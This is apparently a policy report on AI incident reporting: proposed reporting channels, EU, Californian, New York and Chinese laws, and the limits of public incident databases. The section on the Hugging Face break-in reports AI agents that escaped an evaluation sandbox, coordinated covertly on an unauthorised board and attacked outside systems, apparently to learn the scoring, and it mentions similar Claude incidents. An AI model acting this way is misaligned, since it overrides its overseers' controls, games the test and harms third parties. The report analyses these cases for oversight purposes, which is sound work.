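| | Compulsory channel | Confidential channel | Public channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers | Their staff and contractors, and outside researchers | Users, victims, relatives, doctors and lawyers |
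| What they report | Death, serious injury, wrongful detention, loss of income or benefits for over a month, or an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers | Near misses, hazards and mistakes | Any harm or worrying behaviour |
| Recipient | The AI regulator, which informs the regulator for the industry concerned | A research institute with no power to punish | A national contact point, which copies in the deployer and the regulator |
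| Deadlines for reporters | First report within 72 hours of learning that AI may have contributed, full report within 30 days | 10 days after an event for staff who want protection, none for researchers | None |
| Deadlines for recipients | Decide within 5 working days whether to investigate | Screen within 5 working days, and warn others at once if lives are at risk | Check daily for danger to life. The deployer answers within 30 days. |
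| Main fields | System and version, start and end dates, people harmed, severity, safeguards in force, suspected cause, action taken | What went wrong, what prevented harm, system and version, whether others could have the same fault, contact details | What happened, when, which product or where they used it, the harm, screenshots, reference number if any |
| Identity of the reporter | Open to the regulator | Known only to the institute, which destroys the contact details once the case is closed | Optional |
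| What follows | Investigation, orders and fines | Alerts and published lessons | A reply, a possible investigation and monthly totals |

Providers would also report every three months how much people in the country used each version, so the regulator could calculate harm rates. The fine for hiding a severe event has to exceed what a company could save by hiding it, or the country will repeat New York's experience with hiring audits.

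*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes that an independent ombudsman run a single national database. The ombudsman would take compulsory, voluntary and citizens' reports and share information with each industry's regulator, which could impose penalties. A single body is easier for the public to find, but an engineer might not admit a mistake to it if those regulators could search the same database. The institute in this report's design therefore keeps its records separately. The public channel could adopt the Indian proposal's two-stage complaints procedure, in which people go first to the organisation that used the AI and can then appeal to the national body.

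Researchers who report a flaw would agree to wait 30 working days before publishing, the normal maximum delay in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The institute would tell all affected companies and could ask for more time if a fix was close. The companies could not sue researchers who followed the procedure.

The blood thinner case shows how the channels work together. The engineer reports the fault to the institute, which warns every provider of medical chatbots, without identifying her or her company, to test whether their products recognise brand names. A week later, a patient's daughter tells the national contact point that her father took aspirin on the chatbot's advice and had a serious bleed. The contact point informs the clinic, and the clinic's 72 hours begin. The regulator investigates using the clinic's records and the company's logs, and can fine the company without seeing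 the engineer's report.

Her report protects her from dismissal, but the company can still be fined for the bleed. In the railway system, the regulator generally gives the railway the same protection as the worker who reported, yet most railways still did not join. A country that lets staff report without their employer's consent doesn't need to offer the employer anything in return.

The public channel would need the most staff. If it received 30,000 reports a year and each took ten minutes to read and pass on, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, not counting investigations. The confidential channel would get far fewer reports, but its staff would need to understand the technology well enough to question an engineer.

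Reports of the same bleed could reach the authorities through all three channels. The regulator could use the chatbot's reference number to match the daughter's report to the clinic's, but it could not match the engineer's, because the institute does not disclose her identity or her company's. Confidential reports should still lead to warnings, but the regulator should leave them out of its count of harms to avoid counting the same harm twice.

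## What reporting laws require and which harms they miss

Reporting laws for AI are new. Most require companies to tell an authority about severe events, usually only after someone has been hurt. The table below compares five sets of rules. Its first row uses Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, and the SB 53 row uses the law as enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

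| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Article 73 requires no publication |
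| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Article 55 requires no publication |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027. The reports are exempt from the public records law. |
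| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports by that office |
| China, measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content, and illegal activity by users | The "relevant" authorities | No fixed deadline | The measures require no publication |

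Both the EU and California identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Any gap in California's definition could therefore carry over into other states' laws.

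China's 2023 measures mainly control content, so a report under them shows that a chatbot produced something forbidden but not whether it hurt anyone. Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Once an incident is serious enough, most network operators must report it within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one.

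### Which European duties apply today

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as toys and medical devices.

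Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the duty to report as binding since August on providers of AI in regulated products. A provider could argue that no system can be legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. That argument looks stronger, but a cautious company would still report a death, because reporting takes little effort and a court might reject the argument.

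The benefits agency's fraud software would probably fall under the list of sensitive uses, so its provider will not have a clear duty to report until December 2027. If the clinic chatbot counts as a medical device, Article 73 will cover only infringements of fundamental rights, and the company will report a patient's bleed under the EU's medical device law instead. An analyst counting the people AI has injured in Europe will therefore have to combine at least two sets of reports.

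Who receives a report can also depend on whether the same company made the tool and its underlying model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Another company selling the same tool, built on OpenAI's model, would report to a national authority. The official text of the amendments on EUR-Lex gives the reach of such systems and the need for coherence as reasons for the AI Office's role. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should at least receive both companies' reports.

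Article 73 requires the provider to investigate each incident and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This notice requirement is particularly useful to anyone investigating a cause. The chatbot company could still withdraw a faulty update quickly, but it would have to tell the authority first.

Companies are also waiting for guidance. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to explain how to comply with Article 73. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), published on 26 September, offered draft guidance and a reporting template for comment until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk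 were also still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The rules are clearer for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code also agree to fixed reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. So the EU's one unambiguous duty to report AI incidents currently applies to only a few companies.

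### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.
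3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth kind can occur without harm. This was deliberate, since amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis.

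SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, whatever its revenue. People often describe it as a law for companies with revenue above $500 million, but that limit applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

None of the harms in this report's running examples would be reportable under SB 53. A patient who bleeds after bad advice, a man jailed after a false face-recognition match and a family left without benefits have all been seriously harmed, but nobody stole or lost control of a frontier model. California may have good reasons to leave such cases to other laws. Still, a low count of reports under SB 53 would not be evidence that AI rarely hurts people there.

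The reports will also contain little detail. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 does not require the form to include the model's version, the number of people harmed or the amount of use, so the state could not calculate a harm rate from the required information. Members of the public can report confidentially through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

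### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested criteria for reporting and escalating incidents on real cases. They began with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other fields, such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight. The eight criteria are whether AI was a cause, whether the case is out of scope, whether it is dangerous enough to escalate at once, whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the case was a revealing near miss.

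The researchers then applied the criteria, in order, to ten incidents. For each, they asked whether it would have raised an alarm, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. The possible outcomes were escalation to an international response, an alert to share information or offer support, or neither.

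| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
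| Discard | An alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign, and less well for harms that build up from many small ones.

These ten cases are weak evidence about how often reporting laws fail. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. They applied only their own criteria to the incidents, and they based their criticisms of the AI Act and SB 53 on reading those laws alongside the results. One entry in the AI Incident Database appears in two of the ten cases, so the sample is slightly smaller than it looks. Even if the ten incidents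 had been chosen at random and a law caught eight of them, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Two of the most important results, the escalations for deepfakes and psychological harm, also depended heavily on the assessors' judgement. The paper says each harm triggered escalation because its severity, combined across categories, reached level 4 on a five-level scale. But elsewhere it reports that neither harm reached level 4 in any single category, and that the criteria have no way to add up categories.

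The study is more useful for finding gaps in legal definitions than for measuring them. One real case is enough to show that a definition has a gap, because anyone can compare that case with the wording of the law.

### Four reasons laws miss harms

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current laws that lead to missed harms. One is that companies have to wait for confirmed harm before reporting. If a chatbot helps a user design a biological weapon, its provider can see the conversation but not what the user does next. Once the harm is confirmed, it may be too late to prevent. Public health has a better rule for such cases. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same approach where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible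 harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

The second problem is that the laws treat each event separately. Thousands of people, acting separately, used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole episode would rate 4 or 5. An authority that assessed the images one at a time could therefore dismiss them all.

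The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Applied to Grok, that rule would treat the images as one large incident caused by a feature with inadequate safeguards. SB 53 would still not cover it, because nobody died and the law does not list making such images among the kinds of conduct it covers. Article 73 would not clearly cover it either, since a general image generator is not a listed high-risk use. Combining incidents therefore helps only if the law recognises the type of harm.

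A third group of harms goes unreported because companies cannot test whether a harm meets the reporting threshold. The AI Act counts an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but the fraud software's provider cannot tell from its logs whether a stopped payment infringed such an obligation. Someone would first have to list the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each, and find a sign of infringement in the provider's data.

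SB 53's limits of 50 people and $1 billion are much easier to test, but they exclude many harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. They overstate the point slightly, because the limits apply only to the second kind of incident, and a single injury is enough for the first and third. They also quote wording that would count property damage from stolen weights, but the definition that governs reporting requires death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report a theft that cost a company $500 million but injured nobody.

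The financial rules are again a compromise, with several moderate limits that a firm can check, such as effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a failure lasting over 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. An AI law could use similar measures, such as the number of users who received a dangerous answer before the provider fixed the fault.

Finally, reporting laws treat ongoing harm as an event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. This problem has no start date and affects people in many countries continuously. If its existence were enough to trigger a report, companies would have to report constantly, but if only a distinct event counts, they may never have to report it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes in the rate instead, which requires companies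 to agree on what to measure and to keep measuring it.

They go too far in treating the whole 500,000 as harm that has already happened, because the figure, like those from the study of Claude, has no control group. A figure like this is a good reason to require regular data with a comparison group, but not to record half a million incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation of its own models, AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agents exploited a security flaw and were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating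 on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California told reporters the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. That fits the definition, because nobody used stolen weights to hurt anyone and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

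The fourth category arguably applies, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the state would have had to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This may be why the office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still considers it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

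European law is not clear either. The AI Act excludes the testing of models before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This test was supposed to be isolated but ended up inside another company's computers, so a lawyer could argue either that the Act covers it or that it doesn't.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or gaining access to confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

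One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford to comply. OpenAI says its new safeguards are expensive and have delayed research. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good one. A more practical objection is that a duty to monitor doesn't by itself create a duty to report. Under the current definition, a developer could detect a similar break-in within minutes and still have no clear obligation to tell the state.

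On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration also sent the legislature dozens of recommendations, including basic safety standards and a way to shut models down. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) describes Assembly Bill 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in December. The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The legislature can start work on it in January 2027.

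The change from 50 to one has attracted the most attention, but it would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, because nobody was hurt. The bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like those of recent months, in which they lost control of their models. That requirement matters more here, and legislators should keep it if they have to compromise.

For now, the public largely depends on companies to volunteer such information. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It also published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which judged the models' behaviour reckless. Other developers could use these disclosures to check their own test environments. But Anthropic decided what to disclose, when and in how much detail, and a company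 with a worse record might have kept quiet.

### How low should the threshold be?

A high threshold for reporting spares companies work. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A high threshold also keeps the authority from receiving too many trivial reports. Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a full account of how an agent escaped might reveal how they train and test their models.

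One reason to lower the reporting threshold is that developers are usually the only ones who can observe a hazard before it causes harm, and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, they have the least incentive to report it. A lower threshold would also serve the purpose of SB 53 better. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may adopt bad rules, while one that waits may leave people in danger. They see SB 53 as a way out because it generates evidence for later policy. But a definition that leaves out nearly everything short of death or catastrophe will generate very little evidence. The state's first yearly summary could list almost no incidents, even after a year in which companies disclosed dozens of losses of control.

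Reports from frontier developers are unlikely to overwhelm regulators, because only a few companies build frontier models. If they reported 60 losses of control a year and each took an official 40 hours to examine, the work would take 2,400 hours, or between one and two full-time jobs. The risk of too many reports is much more serious under Article 73, which will eventually cover far more providers, many of them small. It therefore makes sense to ask frontier developers to report near misses and ordinary providers to report only clear harm.

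The need to protect trade secrets is a better argument against publishing incident reports than against requiring them. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the public records law and keeps trade secrets out of the yearly summary. California could therefore lower the reporting threshold without exposing any more of a company's methods to its competitors.

The strongest argument for caution is that a broad duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that has to report every escape it detects could avoid filing some reports by monitoring less. OpenAI's proposal would help because a company with a legal duty to monitor couldn't simply avoid reports that way. California should adopt both duties together.

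Outside auditors could check whether companies comply. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work without them. New York's hiring audits showed that an audit can reveal little when the auditor chooses what to examine. An auditor of a frontier developer should at least compare the developer's internal incident log with what the developer told the authorities.

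A better definition for frontier developers would name a few events they must report even if nobody is hurt. The list could start with the theft of model weights, a model giving substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, and an agent breaking into another organisation's computers. A company can usually tell within days whether one of these has happened, but it may never learn whether anyone died as a result.

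## What public incident databases record and what they miss

Reports made under the new laws will mostly stay confidential, so outsiders who want to know how often AI causes harm usually turn to four public incident databases.

| Collection | Where its entries come from | Who selects or labels them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts | Human editors | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 |
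| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles from Event Registry, a news-tracking service | Language models | About 19,700 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Media and legal reports | Its editors | Not comparable, because it also lists controversies and ordinary automation |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model, which only adds labels | The same incidents as the AI Incident Database |

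The OECD's total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's, mainly because the two select and merge entries so differently.

### From a news story to an entry

A local newspaper's story about a clinic chatbot that told a patient on a blood thinner to take aspirin would enter the AI Incident Database only if somebody submitted it. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors send in articles they happen to read. An editor then checks that the incident is not already in the database, and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. Because the database accepts allegations, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles where the evidence calls for them.

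The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws its entries from news articles, so nobody has to submit them. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common label. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar existing entries to determine whether to merge them. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims.

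The OECD's method is fast and covers many countries, but it produces duplicates. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months later will probably become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

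The labels can also be misleading. Of 17 entries from early December 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, eight were labelled hazards. They included the test of an Indian military drone, an investor's warning about human extinction, and a $10 million fund to protect cryptocurrencies from AI. The head of Britain's intelligence service MI6 appeared in two entries, apparently because of one set of remarks, and one entry misspelled her name. The monitor's software also labelled an attempted scam in Taiwan as an incident, although it was a hazard under the OECD's definition because bank staff and police had stopped the victim from losing any money.

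The MIT tracker avoids most of these duplicates because it starts from records that people have edited. However, a language model assigns its labels, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* acknowledges that the tool misclassifies some incidents. The tool stores a short justification for each label, so users can at least check the ones that matter to them.

### Which harms reach the news

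All four collections depend heavily on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

Modest differences at each filter compound into a large distortion. If a dramatic type of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53% of cases reach the database. If a quieter type has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. The two types would appear equally common in the database when the quieter one was about 34 times as common in reality.

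A fatal driverless car crash easily passes the filters, as does a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. The model does real harm, but no single victim can afford to pursue a case, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The benefits agency's wrongful suspensions would probably go unrecorded for similar reasons.

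Language also affects which incidents the databases record. Until November 2024, the OECD's monitor worked from English-language articles, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. In early 2026, Daniel Atherton, editor of the AI Incident Database, tried to correct its language bias by searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for cases it had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). He found fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria that dated back to 2024.

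Such searches improve the collection but distort its trends. The database added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, a rise of 36%. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, explains that he noticed fake videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A regulator who ignored that warning might mistake the effect of an editor's searches for an AI crisis in Kosovo.

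The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an "exponential increase" in incidents, while acknowledging that the media probably cover only a small subset of them. But news coverage of AI has also grown, and the OECD monitor's front page notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure danger either, because more stories about AI company profits would lower it without reducing harm.

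Journalists also rely on the databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a story on the post and called it a study in the headline. A reader who saw both might take them for two independent sources.

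### A test against official collision reports

Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles with a much more complete record, California's collision reports, for each month from January 2019 to February 2025. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California's reports recorded up to 22 collisions.

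The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late news coverage was not the main reason for the weak correlation. Shifting the database's figures by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

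The researchers also applied the same rules to each source to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062, so the database matched the other source's phases barely better than guessing would.

The test was harsh because California had collisions in every month, while the database had no incidents in 46 of them, so those 46 could never match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database also includes incidents outside California and cases involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, and this difference in scope partly explains the weak correlation. The database is still a poor measure of monthly collisions. The paper's exact figures are also less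 trustworthy because it counts 85 months in a period that spans only 74.

In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the AI Incident Database, the average was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. A regulator using only that database could have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

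Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

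The paper nevertheless suggests that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but 39 incidents are too few to show it. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone, so the rate could change just because journalists paid more attention to another state.

### When silence in the press becomes a violation

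In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study whether companies monitor their systems after release. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and used software to search the reports and other data for signs that companies had done what the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and European data protection law call for. In 370 incidents (77.1%), they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires, which they call "non-compliance".

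The figure mostly measures what journalists write about. Journalists covering a wrongful arrest will describe the man's days in jail, and perhaps the false match, but rarely whether the vendor analyses its error logs. A vendor with excellent monitoring and one with none could therefore receive the same coverage, and the software would count both as violators.

The companies also had no such duty at the time. Article 72 did not apply before August 2026, and judging by the size of the database they used, Mumtaz and colleagues sampled incidents recorded months before then. Even now, the rules on which systems count as high-risk are postponed until at least December 2027. Many of the incidents also happened outside the EU or involved systems that the Act would not treat as high-risk. At most, the study can show that a company did not visibly do something that a later law would have required of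 some companies.

Mumtaz and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. They say their method cannot replace a legal judgement, and they include a category for "insufficient evidence". For data protection law, they put 92.2% of the relevant cases in that category. The same label would have been right for most of the 370 incidents.

The most striking result in Mumtaz and colleagues' study is partly circular. Among the 24 incidents detected by a company's own monitoring, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that the companies in the small group may have been better run anyway. However, their coding table lists "detection method" as one of the two signs of compliance with Article 72. An incident detected through monitoring therefore counted as evidence of monitoring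 almost by definition, so a gap would appear even if monitoring had no other benefit.

A regulator that wants to know whether companies monitor their systems should ask a random sample of companies for their monitoring plans and recent results. It could use the 480 incidents to choose which industries to ask first.

### What the databases are good for

Incident databases are best at revealing new kinds of harm, because a few cases can be enough. In early 2026 Atherton noticed a cluster of seven incidents in which AI agents or similar tools went wrong during ordinary work. One reportedly deleted a company's main database, and another a folder with 15 years of family photos. Seven cases can't show how common such accidents are, but a regulator can use them to ask developers a precise question about how often their agents delete files without being asked to.

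A database can also set a lower bound on harm. If it holds 12 well-documented wrongful arrests, at least 12 have happened, and methods for estimating how many are missing can start from that count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound. This is a safer assumption for common harms such as scams than for rare ones. Using the OECD's 77 matches as a minimum number of self-harm cases would have been a serious error.

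The records are also useful for case studies. One describes an alert, reportedly generated by AI, that warned of sepsis in a dialysis patient. The patient nearly received intravenous fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. A hospital could use that single record to check whether its own alerts account for kidney disease. Abraham and colleagues read the entries on driverless cars and identified Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and exit, which the monthly counts had obscured. However, they already knew the official figures, so this doesn't prove that a panel without those figures would do as well.

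### Checks before citing a count

1. Find out what the number includes. The OECD's total combines incidents with hazards, and one incident in the AI Incident Database can have dozens of reports.
2. Read at least 30 entries chosen at random. Count how many are duplicates, general warnings or events in which nobody was hurt, and publish that share with the total.
3. Sort by the date of the event, and treat recent months as incomplete. For autonomous vehicles, reports in the AI Incident Database lagged the event by an average of 170 days.
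4. Look for changes in method, such as the OECD's switch to language models in November 2024 or a special search of one country's press.
5. Compare the count with an official record if one exists, even if it covers only one state or one industry.
6. Word the claim to fit the evidence. "The database lists 12 alleged cases as of 31 July" is safe, while "AI caused 12 cases this year" usually is not.

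## Turning incident counts into harm rates and trends

To tell whether a harm is getting worse, a regulator needs a harm rate for at least two periods. Public databases record only some of the harm and none of the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues have developed a method for estimating what is missing from these databases using public sources. An analyst writes a precise question, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, grades the evidence and classifies the trend. Each question takes an hour or two, so even a small agency could work through many.

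### Writing the monitoring question

A monitoring question has four parts, which fit the form *among [subjects] with [an opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] happen per [period]?*

| Part | Clinic chatbot | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patients on a blood thinner | Conversations between people in the US and chatbots |
| Opportunity | They ask the chatbot about pain relief | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
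| Harmful event | A serious bleed after following the advice | The chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Period | Calendar year | Calendar year |

The first two parts define the exposure, which determines whether the clinic chatbot's harm rate is 2 or 40 per 100,000 consultations. An analyst who writes the question down has to choose the exposure before seeing the result.

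Regulators can ask several good questions about the same harm. A regulator worried about children could ask only about teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicides linked to chatbots. But a question about teenagers who killed themselves with a chatbot's help is too narrow, because a database will hold few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides. It is better to widen such a question.

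In the self-harm example, the harmful event is a bad response, which may or may not lead to an injury, so the result can't show whether more people died.

### Grading the evidence

The analyst grades the estimates of harm and exposure separately, and confidence in the result is only as high as the weaker grade.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
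| 2 | Combine partial sources | Census figures multiplied by the share of people who report scam calls in a survey |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Specialists' estimates of a harm that nobody records |
| 4 | Abstain | No usable figure |

An analyst should abstain if the experts cannot agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. This limit is generous, because a range from 1,000 to 90,000 would pass but could hide a tenfold increase.

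A lower bound taken from an incident database needs checking too. Of the AI Incident Database's 12 matches for the self-harm question in 2025, only six were individual cases. Three were reports of safety tests, and three described broad patterns, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. The database can't show a trend either, because the method requires at least three matches in each year and 2024 had only two.

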